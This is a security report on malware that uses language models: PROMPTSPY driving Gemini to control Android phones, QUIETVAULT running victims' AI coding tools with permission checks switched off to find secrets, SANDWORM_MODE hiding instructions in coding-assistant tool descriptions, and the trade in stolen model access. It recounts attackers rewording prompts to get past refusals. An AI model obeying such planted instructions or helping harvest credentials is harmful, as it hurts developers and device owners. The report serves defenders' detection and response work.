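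The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY in February 2026, after somebody in Argentina uploaded four samples to VirusTotal. It was an extended version of VNCSpy, which had appeared on VirusTotal a month earlier in three samples from Hong Kong. Both programs let an operator watch the screen of the victim's phone and tap, swipe and type on it. They rely on Android's Accessibility Service, which lets apps for disabled people read the screen and press buttons. The victim has to switch this service on.

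PROMPTSPY added Gemini for one small job, which is to lock the malware in Android's list of recently used apps. Many phones offer this lock, which makes an app harder to close. The gesture differs between manufacturers, so a fixed script of taps would fail on many phones. PROMPTSPY instead shows the victim a loading screen, opens the list, and sends Gemini the phone's model and the text, type and position of everything on the screen. It performs the gesture that Gemini returns, sends the new screen, and repeats this until Gemini reports that the app is locked. The prompt tells Gemini not to report success without visible evidence, presumably because a wrong answer would end the loop too early.

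ESET's Lukáš Štefanko told Computer Weekly that generative AI plays only a minor role in PROMPTSPY but could greatly increase the number of potential victims by making the malware work on almost any phone.

It isn't clear whether PROMPTSPY has had any victims. It came from a dedicated website and was never on Google Play. The app was named MorganArg, had an icon like Chase bank's, and opened what was probably a fake bank page. A related app, signed with the same developer certificate, showed the same page in Spanish and offered an "update" that ESET suspects led to PROMPTSPY. The websites were offline by the time the researchers looked, and ESET's products had not detected the malware on any customer's phone, so ESET said it might be a proof of concept. But a fake bank site and a companion app are a lot of work for a demonstration, which suggests that somebody at least planned to rob people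 in Argentina. The code contains debugging notes in simplified Chinese, and ESET concluded with medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment.

### What Google added

Google Threat Intelligence Group re-examined PROMPTSPY in May 2026 and thought it could use Gemini for more tasks. The general instructions for reading a screen are hard-coded, but a separate routine adds the goal, so the same code could navigate other parts of the phone. ESET had written that the prompt can't be changed. The two accounts are compatible if only the goal varies, but the exchange ESET published includes only one goal, locking the app.

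Google's analysts also found that PROMPTSPY can record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later to get back into the phone. If the phone goes idle, the operators can restart the malware through Firebase Cloud Messaging, Google's service for sending notifications to apps. The malware also puts an invisible layer over the uninstall button so that it doesn't respond to the victim's taps. ESET says victims can remove the malware by restarting the phone in Safe Mode, where third-party apps don't run, and uninstalling it there.

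PROMPTSPY starts with default credentials and server addresses from its code, but its operators can use the C2 channel to replace a revoked Gemini key or change the relay server used for remote control. Google Threat Intelligence Group took this as a sign that the developers expected defenders to block parts of their system. ESET had also listed receiving a Gemini key among the C2 channel's functions, so the ability to replace keys is one of the better-supported facts about the program.

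### Three ways to supply a key

| Design | What revocation stops | For how long | What still works without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedded key (PROMPTFLUX) | Rewriting, in every copy with that key | Until the attacker distributes a new version | Starting at login; copying itself to other drives |
| Several embedded keys (LAMEHUG) | Very little, unless the provider cancels them all | Until the program tries a spare key, or until a new version if none is left | Probably only the decoy and an upload with nothing in it |
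| Keys sent through the C2 channel (PROMPTSPY) | Automatic locking of the app on newly infected phones | Until the operators send another key | Remote control, PIN theft and blocking of uninstallation |

If the malware has only one embedded key and no update function, revoking that key may permanently cut off its access to the model on computers it has already infected, because the attacker has no easy way to install a new version.

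When malware contains several keys, the effect of revoking them depends on how the provider learns about them. LAMEHUG contains roughly 270 tokens. If a provider noticed and cancelled one every two days, the malware would have a working token for nearly 18 months, unless somebody sent the provider the whole list from the file.

With keys supplied remotely, there is no list to exhaust. If each key lasts for a time d before the provider cancels it, and the operators take a time r to replace it, the share of time without a model is:

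r ÷ (r + d)

For example, if a key lasts a week and the operators need an hour to send a new one, the malware can't use Gemini for 0.6% of the time. If Google cancelled each key after an hour, that share would rise to 50%. These times are hypothetical, but they show why revocation doesn't achieve much unless the provider finds the next key quickly.

PROMPTSPY's design may make that easier, because its instructions to the model stay the same when the key changes. They are long and unusual, unlike HONESTCUE's, and according to ESET they are fixed in the code along with the choice of model. Google could look for the same instructions arriving with a different key and cancel that key after its first few requests. The operators would then have to distribute a new version, as they would with an embedded key. An analyst could also run the malware on a test phone, since a C2 server that sends keys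 to infected phones may send one there too. Both ideas are inferences from the design, and Google hasn't said that it did either.

Even a well-timed revocation would only make the operator's work less convenient. An app that Gemini has already helped to lock stays locked, even after a restart. On a new phone, an operator could probably lock the app by hand over the remote connection, provided they connected before the victim or the system closed it. VNCSpy offered the same remote control without Gemini, which is good evidence that the rest of the program has little need for a model. Revocation would matter more if later versions gave Gemini the wider role that Google's analysts expect.

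### The account, the payment and the server

The owner of the Google account behind a Gemini key can create another key in moments, so cancelling the key alone doesn't prevent new ones. If Google disables the account, all of its keys stop working and the owner can't use it to create more. The payment method may reveal other accounts, because an attacker who registers ten accounts under different names may still pay for them with one card.

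Attackers can also make individual accounts expendable. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes UNC5673, a group linked to China, using relay software that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Banning one account reduces the pool's capacity but leaves the other accounts available. Google's report also lists a control panel that criminals could use to manage hundreds of stolen or rotating accounts. It doesn't connect any of these tools to PROMPTSPY, but they could be useful to an operator who can send new keys to every phone.

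Attackers can also replace a revoked key with a stolen one, whose payment details lead to the victim of the theft. According to Help Net Security, Google found a C2 server with a dashboard for sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. An attacker who had tested stolen keys this way would know which replacements worked before sending them out.

SecurityBrief US, reporting on the same Google research, says that average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026, so replacing a revoked key should cost a buyer more than it did a year ago. But the demand is for premium access and coding tools, while PROMPTSPY uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, so its operators may hardly notice the increase.

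Some criminal services rely on a few API accounts to serve all their customers. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model although it relied on commercial companies' APIs. Closing the accounts behind a service like that could interrupt it for all its customers at once, which revoking a single customer's own key would not do.

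The C2 server is probably the best target for disrupting PROMPTSPY, because it sends the phones both new keys and the operators' commands. ESET traced the server to Amazon's network, so Amazon could presumably have shut it down. But if the operators are warned, they can use the server to move the phones to new infrastructure first. Firebase might also let them reach the phones after a shutdown, although Google's analysts describe it only as a way to restart the malware.

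The order therefore matters. If Google cancels the key first, the operators learn that somebody is investigating and have time to move. If the host takes down the server first, the phones may keep using their last key for a while, but the operators can no longer see the victims' screens, which is a much bigger loss to them than Gemini. It would be safest to cancel the key and shut down the server and the Firebase project on the same day, which requires Google and the server's host to cooperate.

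### Revoking at once or watching first

A provider that finds a key used by malware can cancel it immediately or leave it working for a while to learn more. PROMPTSPY's requests would be unusually informative because each contains the phone's model and a description of its screen, and arrives from a network address. Google could use them to estimate how many phones were infected and roughly where they were. It could also identify new versions from changes in the prompt, and learn from any new goal what else the operators wanted to automate.

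If Google delayed revoking PROMPTSPY's key, Gemini would go on helping the malware. How much harm a delay does depends on the program. MalTerminal can't produce ransomware without a model, and LAMEHUG can't collect documents without one, so waiting would allow harm that revocation could prevent. PROMPTSPY's operators can watch a victim enter a bank password whether or not the key is revoked. Google would also be collecting descriptions of victims' screens while it waited, which is hard to justify if nobody uses them to help those victims.

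A provider can still learn about the operation after revoking the key. It has any logs it kept, and infected devices may keep sending requests with the revoked key. These requests fail, but the provider's servers can record the addresses they come from. If the operators supply keys remotely, revoking one also forces them to reveal another, and perhaps another account. Alternatively, the provider could leave the key valid and have a classifier block Gemini's answers, so that requests kept arriving but the malware got no help. PROMPTSPY's prompt allows the model to report that a task is impossible, so the operators might take some time to notice the blocking.

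All of this is reasoning. No provider has published a case of deliberately leaving a key active in LLM-enabled malware, or of cancelling one within hours and measuring the result. The closest cases involve people using Gemini directly:

- Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker who got help by pretending to take part in a hacking competition, and kept using the pretext for several weeks. Google then disabled the attacker's assets. It doesn't say that it waited on purpose, and it may simply have noticed late.
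- Help Net Security reports that a Chinese-linked spying group tried to build an automated tool for breaking into networks with Gemini's help. Google disabled the assets, and the activity never went beyond attempts to build the tool. This looks like early intervention, though it isn't clear how long Google had known.

The server with the stolen secrets is a better example of what analysts can learn by watching an attacker. When Google's analysts found it, it was exposing the configuration files of an automated reconnaissance system. Shortly afterwards it became the working dashboard for stolen keys. But the analysts saw this change by observing the attacker's server, which didn't require any provider to keep answering the attacker's requests.

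Google has less need than most providers would to monitor its API for PROMPTSPY's queries, because it also runs Play Protect, which checks apps on Android phones and can look for the malware there. Hugging Face had no comparable tool for the computers that LAMEHUG infected.

### What Google did, and what came next

Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY. It doesn't list them, so they could include Gemini keys, whole accounts or the Firebase project. It also doesn't say when this happened, how many phones were affected, or whether the operators came back with new keys. ESET had never seen the malware on a customer's phone, so its figures can't show a decline.

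Google also says it has found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play, but this isn't a result of the action, because ESET had already reported that the malware was never there. Play Protect is more useful because it works on the phone, so it can protect people from the remote control and PIN theft that revocation doesn't stop. It is on by default on phones with Google Play Services. ESET had shared its findings with Google, and Play Protect already covered the known versions when ESET published its report. A new version could still get through until Google recognised it.

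In September 2026, the mobile security company Zimperium described RatHat, another Android program that sends a model the contents of the screen and gets back coordinates to tap. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* reports that the prompts are in Mandarin and that a graph in Zimperium's analysis suggests the model is Gemini. There is no evidence that PROMPTSPY's developers were involved. If the graph is right, someone was still building malware that used Gemini in the same way four months after Google reported its action.

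Disabling one group's accounts would probably not have prevented that. Training Gemini to refuse such requests might do more, but testing tools and aids for blind users also need to find buttons on a screen, so a broad refusal would affect them too.

RatHat's operators would also keep their access to a phone if the provider revoked their key after the malware had opened a tunnel to their server. Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, explains that the malware turns on Wireless Debugging, a feature for app developers, and reads the pairing code off the screen. This lets it run commands outside the limits Android places on ordinary apps and open the tunnel, which is permanent. The model may help the malware find the right settings, but the tunnel works without it.

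## QUIETVAULT and stolen keys: when the account belongs to a victim

Revoking a key works best when the attacker owns the account behind it. QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' credentials, has no key of its own. It runs an AI tool that the victim has already installed and logged in to, so the provider sees an existing customer on their usual computer. Other attackers steal API keys and use or resell them. The victim is then billed for the requests and loses access if the provider closes the account.

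### The Nx compromise

Google Threat Intelligence Group listed QUIETVAULT in November 2025 among the malware it had seen in operations, but didn't say how the program reached its victims. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* identifies it as the code that attackers put into Nx in August 2025. Developers install Nx, a tool for building and testing software, through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The identification is solid because the prompt and repository name that Google Cloud gives for QUIETVAULT match those that other researchers found in the infected Nx packages.

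The attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's GitHub workflows to steal a token for publishing packages. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, dated the first malicious version to 22:32 UTC on 26 August and counted eight versions in just over two hours. Google Cloud gives 24 August, which may be the date of an earlier step in the attack. npm removed the malicious versions at 02:44, about four hours after the first appeared. That was long enough to reach many developers, since Nx had 4 million downloads a week according to Kurmi, or 4.6 million according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*.

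QUIETVAULT ran automatically when a developer installed an infected version of Nx on Linux or macOS. It collected the developer's GitHub and npm tokens and the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. It then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded the data there, so the attackers didn't need a C2 server. Some victims never chose to install the new version, because the Nx plugin for a popular code editor fetched and ran the latest Nx to check its version number.

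Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz collected the leaked data from more than 1,000 victims. Their report, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, estimates that the leak exposed the secrets of over 1,700 users, including more than 2,000 distinct secrets that worked. In a second wave, attackers used the GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

Google Cloud describes an attack on one company that began with a single stolen token. An employee's editor plugin triggered the malware, and two days later a group that Google calls UNC6426 was exploring the company's GitHub account. Within 72 hours of the theft, the group had full administrator rights in the company's Amazon cloud, where it copied files and shut down production servers. The company noticed after three days.

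### What the AI search added

QUIETVAULT checked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. Developers type requests to these tools in a terminal, and the tools can search files and run commands. The malware started whichever it found, with the usual permission requests switched off, and gave it a fixed prompt to list files that might contain secrets. The program searching the victim's folders was therefore legitimate software. The malware then uploaded the listed files along with the tokens.

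This part of the attack mostly failed. Wiz found that about half the victims had at least one of the tools. Some tools were badly configured, and some Claude users had problems with their credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but by default it could search only the current project's folder, which blocked nearly another quarter of its searches. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The search got data out in under a quarter of cases.

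The attackers rewrote the prompt at least twice during the night. In one version, they claimed to be running an authorised penetration test, a simulated attack that the owner has agreed to. Wiz links this phrase to refusals, so the claim probably made the model more likely to refuse.

Wiz's sample contained more than 20,000 files from the AI search, but they held fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, under 5% of the 2,000 secrets in the whole leak. Most of the secrets in these files were for AI services and cloud platforms, so when the search worked, it used the victim's AI account to find more AI keys.

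Ordinary code collected the tokens used in the later break-ins. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, describes a case in which the AI tool's prompts helped to find and steal GitHub and npm tokens. But in the code that Kurmi published, QUIETVAULT gets both directly, by running a standard GitHub command and reading npm's settings file. Mandiant's broader judgement, that it doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, fits this evidence better.

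### The request as the provider sees it

Most of the signals that could expose HONESTCUE's account would not help here. The victim's account has a normal history and a valid payment method, and the request comes from the developer's address through the provider's software. Coding assistants also routinely receive requests to list configuration files.

The repeated prompt is still a good clue, as with LAMEHUG. If half of 1,700 victims had an AI tool, and most of those had Claude, Anthropic may have received the same prompts from several hundred unrelated customers in one night. A model's refusal protected that customer from the search, but the developer probably never saw it because the tool was running in the background. A provider that noticed the same refused prompt across hundreds of accounts could have warned their owners.

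It is unclear whether any of the three providers did this. Revoking access would have been the wrong response, because every account belonged to a victim and the malware had already taken the GitHub tokens by other means. Blocking the prompts and warning the customers would have been more useful. Removing the packages from npm stopped new infections from that source, regardless of which AI tool a victim had.

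### What shows on the developer's computer

Endpoint detection usually misses the prompts of LLM-enabled malware. But QUIETVAULT includes its prompt in the command that starts the AI tool, so any log that records full command lines contains the prompt in plain text.

The tools may also keep their own records. In *Commanding attention*, Griggs, who works for the security company Red Canary, describes local files where Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool store users' prompts. He also had Claude Code create a harmless file in three different ways and examined the traces. The logs recorded which program started Claude and which files Claude then created. He concluded that these tools pose no special monitoring problem and that established methods still apply, such as watching sensitive folders and tracing which process started which.

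For QUIETVAULT, the chain of processes is the best evidence. A developer normally starts an AI tool from a terminal or an editor, but here installing a package ran a script that started the tool. When Kurmi ran an infected version under StepSecurity's monitoring product, the product flagged the connections to GitHub during installation, and the process log showed the script requesting the GitHub token. Claude Code and the malicious script both ran in Node, a common program for running JavaScript, so the name of the parent process isn't enough by itself, and an analyst has to follow the chain back to the installation.

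Several companies have published rules that detect AI tools started without permission checks. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* covers Windows, macOS and Linux. According to its notes, reproduced on detection.fyi, some developers and automated build systems routinely run tools this way and may need exceptions. An exception for every developer's machine would remove the rule from the computers that QUIETVAULT attacked. Exempting only particular parent programs, such as a company's build script, would be safer.

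Splunk has three detections for QUIETVAULT, compared with 14 for LAMEHUG. One detects permission checks being switched off, another detects the command that reports the current user's name, and the third detects changes to the files that configure a new terminal session. QUIETVAULT added a shutdown command to those files, so that opening a terminal would try to turn the computer off. This sabotage also alerted developers that something was wrong. All three detections rely on Linux's audit log, so they don't cover infected Macs.

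Griggs also points out that the same prompt can cause very different actions on two computers, depending on which extra tools the AI can use. When he connected Claude to a tool on another server, the logs on Claude's machine showed only an outgoing connection, and the file appeared elsewhere. A detection rule that matches only one exact sequence of actions will therefore miss some attacks.

### After Nx

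npm and the Nx team changed how they publish packages. Kurmi reports that by the afternoon of 27 August, Nx had mandatory two-factor authentication for its maintainers and no longer accepted publishing tokens of the kind the attackers had stolen.

It is less clear what the AI tools' makers changed. They kept the option to skip permission checks. Elastic's rule, which cites a November 2025 blog post, still describes options from the makers that turn off the checks or approve every action. Removing the option would break legitimate uses such as automated build systems, where nobody is present to approve actions. Gemini's restriction to one folder was already a default at the time of the attack. Judging by Wiz's figures, such limits can stop about as many searches as a model's refusals.

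Attackers have since found a way to use a victim's AI tool without starting it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign that used at least 19 npm packages. The malware added fake tools to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The tools looked harmless, but their descriptions contained hidden instructions to read the developer's keys and save them in a folder for later theft. Because the developer starts the assistant normally, a rule that checks the parent process would not flag it. Monitoring access to the key files could still detect the attack.

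SANDWORM_MODE also searched for API keys from nine model providers. Malware now routinely steals such keys. In May 2026, attackers compromised Nx again, this time through its editor plugin, and the malware collected Claude Code's configuration along with passwords and cloud credentials. The malicious version was available for only 11 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026). Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading npm malware, now checks 469 places for credentials, including AI tools' settings, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

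### How thieves take model access

The term LLMjacking, meaning the theft or misuse of someone else's model access, dates from 2024, when the security company Sysdig described a thief testing stolen credentials on ten AI services. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* cites Sysdig's estimate that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day.

Losses have grown since then. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report as putting losses at more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers.

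Some attackers steal API keys directly. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes one group that collected keys from public GitHub repositories. More often, attackers steal a credential for an organisation's whole cloud account and use it to reach the models. Malware on developers' computers steals both API keys and cloud credentials. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese summary of Google's September 2026 report, reports that password stealers such as LUMMAC.V2 now search AI tools' local settings files, which often contain paid API keys in plain text.

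A company can lose money this way even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers turned on AI services that were switched off in the victim's account. A group that Google calls UNC6993 also created more API keys inside its victims' cloud projects. In a case summarised by ITmedia, the attacker started with a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The attacker then switched on Google's Gemini Enterprise, created a new account to keep access, and requested a larger allowance of graphics processors, at the victim's expense.

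### What the access costs to buy

Many people who steal access don't use it themselves. Google's analysts describe one group breaking in and another running an "LLM Mixer", a service that pools and resells stolen access. These services do the same job for paying customers that UNC5673's relay software does for a spying group.

Jet Night, one of the mixers, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, supposedly including the most advanced models. Help Net Security says a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts conclude from this gap that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. One supplier's stolen keys were used for more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost their owner nearly $1 million.

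Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports discounts of 40–60% at silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 providers. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* traces the marketplace's supply to exposed or poorly protected AI servers, which the operation found by scanning the internet. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports discounts of up to 97%, at which a $200 subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

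That guarantee suggests that revocation hurts the sellers, who have to find another account each time. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the theft and cancelled their keys. But the guarantee also moves the loss from the buyer to the seller, so a malware author who buys access this way can treat a cancelled account as a short interruption.

### Small bills and large ones

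The evidence that LLM-enabled malware uses stolen access is weaker than the evidence for the trade in stolen access. Even LAMEHUG's tokens are only probably stolen. Intezer says it is unclear whether the malware carries a token or registers for one when it runs, because Hugging Face has a free tier that doesn't require a credit card. Intezer's view conflicts with Cato Networks' count of the malware's tokens.

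The November report has a clearer case. TechRadar describes an attacker who used proxies in a victim's cloud to offer several companies' models under the name D1337-KAIROS. The attacker also installed a backdoor that queried a model to work through instructions and then ran commands. It isn't clear whose account paid for those queries, but the attacker was already using the victim's cloud.

Malware adds far less to a victim's bill than a reseller does. LAMEHUG needs two short replies per run. A thousand infected computers would send 2,000 requests, which would probably cost no more than a few dollars with a small coding model. A reseller's customers can send hundreds of thousands of long requests to the most expensive models. An alert for unusual spending should therefore catch the reseller, but a malware author who keeps a stolen key private could use it for months without the owner noticing.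 Thieves already rely on this when they test keys. The group that searched GitHub, for example, sent requests too small to set off its victims' alerts.

Reselling a stolen key makes the theft more likely to be discovered. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that in May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests pass through a hijacked account in two minutes, many of them apparently from a reseller's customers. If malware's requests were among them, the owner would discover the theft because of the other customers' requests.

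### Catching a leaked key

The recognisable formats that helped SentinelLABS find malware also help providers find keys that their customers have leaked. GitHub scans public code for these formats and reports matches to participating providers, which can warn the customer or cancel the key. Some cancel automatically. Google Cloud disables any of its service-account keys that it finds exposed, unless the customer has chosen otherwise. (A service account is one that belongs to a program and not to a person.)

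Scanning works best on keys that were leaked carelessly. QUIETVAULT encoded its stolen data three times before uploading it, so a search for plain key formats would have missed it, even though the repositories were public and had nearly identical names. Scanning also can't find a key that a thief copied from a private computer and never published.

Account owners have little time to act once a key is exposed. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Hijacking Access to Cloud-based AI Models With Exposed Keys* reports a test in which the security firm Entro Labs deliberately left working Amazon cloud keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Attackers began abusing exposed keys in under 19 minutes.

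Owners and platforms are much slower. On the morning of 27 August, after the Nx attack, GitHub hid the repositories containing the stolen data. Wiz then checked how many of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked.

| Time of check | Leaked GitHub tokens still valid |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| Evening of 30 August, after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk | About 5% |

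Owners themselves cancelled only about a tenth of the GitHub tokens in a day and a half. GitHub then cancelled most of the rest within a day. Over 40% of the npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis, several days after the attack. Wiz didn't publish similar figures over time for AI keys. Those may be cancelled faster, because misuse costs their owners money, or more slowly, because nobody cancels them in bulk.

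Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations about leaked data, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about the leak. The data was often in an employee's personal GitHub account, outside the employer's view. Unit 42 points out that the billing period can also hide a theft of AI access, because the owner may see nothing until the thief has used a huge amount.

Spending limits protect an owner who hasn't noticed. The Jet Night supplier's victim lost roughly $2,000 a minute. At that rate:

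| What stops the thief (hypothetical) | Time | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit of $1,000 | 30 seconds | $1,000 |
| An alert that somebody acts on quickly | 15 minutes | $30,000 |
| An alert that somebody reads after a meeting | 1 hour | $120,000 |
| Nothing until the next morning | 8 hours | Nearly $1 million |

A badly set alert does less harm than a badly set hard limit, which may cut off the company's own customers on a busy day. Billing figures can arrive late, so a limit on requests per minute takes effect sooner than one based on spending. In CrowdStrike's case, this kind of throttling ended the two-minute burst.

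Limits are weaker against an intruder who controls the cloud account and not just one key. The attacker in ITmedia's case could request a larger allowance. TechRadar described another attacker who got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts, while tracking the costs on the victim's billing page. Mandiant advises defenders to watch for changes to AI accounts and services. For a company that doesn't use AI, an alert for anyone switching on a model service would come before the first large charge and should produce very few false alarms.

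### What a stolen key tells an investigator

A stolen key identifies the victim of the theft, not the attacker. Finding the thief may not identify the malware's author either, because stolen credentials are often passed on to others. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* found that in the first half of 2026, groups were using credentials that others had stolen months earlier. A malware author could have bought a key from somebody who bought it from the thief.

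Resale also hides the infected computers, because the provider sees the address of the mixer's server instead of theirs. But the mixer has to pass on the customer's text for the model to answer it. When malware uses resold access, its hard-coded prompt is therefore more useful for tracking it than the account is.

Investigators can get help from the owner of a stolen key that they wouldn't get from the owner of a fraudulently registered account. The victim can identify which requests were legitimate, and the victim's cloud logs may show how the thief got in. In one of Google's cases, an attacker registered a web address that resembled one of the victim's internal machines and used it to channel the company's AI access to a resale service called newapi.pro. An address like that gives investigators a lead they wouldn't have from the key alone.

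### Cancelling a key that somebody needs

A legitimate product may depend on the stolen key. If the provider cancels the key without warning, the product stops working until its developers install a new one. The owner can avoid this outage by moving the product to a new key before cancelling the old one, but the thief can keep using the stolen key until it is cancelled.

Both delays last about as long as it takes to install the new key, so the owner can compare the cost of an hour's outage with that of an hour's theft. Cancelling at once is almost always cheaper when a reseller is spending $2,000 a minute, but when malware is spending a few cents a day, the outage would cost the owner more. That malware still harms the people whose computers it attacks, and they have no say in the decision. A provider that knows the key is in malware therefore has good reason to act even if the owner would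 prefer to wait.

To reduce the damage, the provider could refuse only requests that contain the malware's prompt, as it could with PROMPTSPY, and keep serving the product until the owner has changed keys. If the product runs on a fixed server, the provider could also accept the key only from the owner's known IP addresses. These suggestions are inferences from how the requests work. A provider would need enough staff or automation to handle customers individually.

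Google Cloud instead disables keys automatically, accepting some outages in return for speed. Disabling a key is also easier to undo than deleting it. Automatic disabling seems the better default for keys exposed on a public website, given how quickly attackers used the ones that Entro Labs left exposed.

An owner who replaces only the key found in the malware file may leave the attacker with other keys, like those UNC6993 made, or with a hidden account. One intruder disguised such an account as an internal tool for reducing bills. Kurmi advised QUIETVAULT's victims to replace every credential on the infected computer, including the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q keys, because the malware could read them all.

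## SesameOp and a false model endpoint: what network monitoring can show

A company that doesn't run a model and has no copy of the malware can still monitor its own network traffic. Two programs that disguised ordinary remote control as model traffic show what this monitoring can and cannot reveal. SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft (2025) described in November, received commands and returned results through OpenAI's servers. The other program, which Akamai analysed, contacted the attackers' own server at an address that imitated a model endpoint. Neither is LLM-enabled malware in the strict sense, because neither is known to have queried a model.

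### Orders left in an OpenAI account

Microsoft's incident-response team found SesameOp in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an organisation it doesn't name. The intruders had been there for several months. They ran commands through web shells, scripts on a web server that carry out an attacker's instructions. They had also made utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers, load malicious libraries, and they used those utilities to relay the commands. The team searched for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries, and SesameOp was among the files it found.

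OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build customised assistants and store messages and files for them. The SesameOp backdoor used only the storage. It logged in with an embedded key, looked for an entry with the infected computer's name, and created one if there was none. It then read the account's list of assistants, using their description fields as labels. One label meant the backdoor should wait for a set time, and another meant a command was ready. In the second case, the backdoor fetched the encrypted message, deleted it from the account and ran the command. It then posted the encrypted result under a third label for the operators to collect.

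Microsoft says that the SesameOp backdoor doesn't use OpenAI's features for running models, and a review of the account found only limited API calls. Because no model generated any output, training a model to refuse malicious requests would have made no difference, and a classifier looking for malicious prompts would have had no prompts to classify.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and the account the attackers were believed to have used. Microsoft doesn't say how quickly this happened or whether the attackers had other ways to send commands. The account could also have helped identify victims, because SesameOp created entries named after the computers it infected. Neither company has said whether OpenAI used those names to warn anyone.

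OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* named the Responses API as its replacement. Retiring the API would stop the version of SesameOp that Microsoft studied from working on any infected computer, but its developers could adapt the malware to another service that stores text.

### A model's address with no model behind it

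The program that Akamai's researchers found tried to connect to a bare IP address first. If that failed, it contacted a cloud function (a small program that a customer runs on a cloud company's servers) hosted by the Chinese provider Tencent. The function's address ended in /v1/chat/completions, the path that OpenAI introduced for chat requests and many other providers have copied.

A normal request to that path includes a model name, a list of messages, and an authorization header with the API key. This program sent only an encoded string that held an initial description of the victim's computer. The reply it expected was also in the wrong format, and contained an encoded instruction for the malware. The program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker run commands, copy files and take screenshots on the victim's machine.

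Akamai's researchers thought the attackers chose the URL path to look legitimate to network administrators. They acknowledge that the attackers could in theory have had a model behind the address, with the prompts on their own server, but the malware didn't need one.

VirusTotal already listed the file as malicious, and it had matched several YARA rules, before the researchers examined its requests and found the missing fields that exposed the disguise. SesameOp was discovered through unusual libraries on a computer. Network monitoring therefore caught neither attack, though both cases show what a monitor could have looked for.

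### What a network defender can check

| Check | SesameOp | The false endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Which program makes the call | Probably a Visual Studio utility | An unfamiliar program |
| Whether the destination is a real provider | Yes, OpenAI | No, a customer's function on Tencent's cloud |
| Whether the machine has a reason to call it | Plausible on a programmer's computer | Depends on whether the company uses Tencent |
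| Timing and volume | Waits for periods that the operators set | A failed connection to an IP address comes first |
| Form of the decrypted request | Valid, but for storage, with another encrypted layer inside | No authorization header, model name or messages |

Finding the name of the program that made a connection requires data from the computer as well as the network. Microsoft published a search that combines the two. For each program that contacts OpenAI's API, it counts the connections, the days on which they occurred, and the computers involved. A coding assistant should appear on many programmers' machines, while a compromised utility might appear on one or two. Analysts can start with the short list of rare programs, though some may be harmless, such as a script an employee wrote.

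The program's name can mislead analysts when malware runs inside legitimate software, as SesameOp did. They could easily mistake a Visual Studio tool's connection to OpenAI for a new AI feature. The alert that Microsoft lists for SesameOp detects the technique that made a trusted program load the malicious library, not the connection to OpenAI.

Checking the destination works well against the false endpoint if the defender looks at the server's name as well as the path, because anyone can create a URL ending in /v1/chat/completions. But a company may not recognise every legitimate provider, and some providers' addresses also serve unrelated traffic. Hugging Face, for example, hosts files as well as running models.

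A machine's purpose is often more informative than the destination of its traffic. If a payroll server that has never used a language model starts contacting OpenAI every few minutes, that is worth investigating, even though the same traffic would be normal on a programmer's laptop. This check requires an inventory of what each machine is for, which many companies maintain poorly. It works better for servers because their traffic changes less from week to week.

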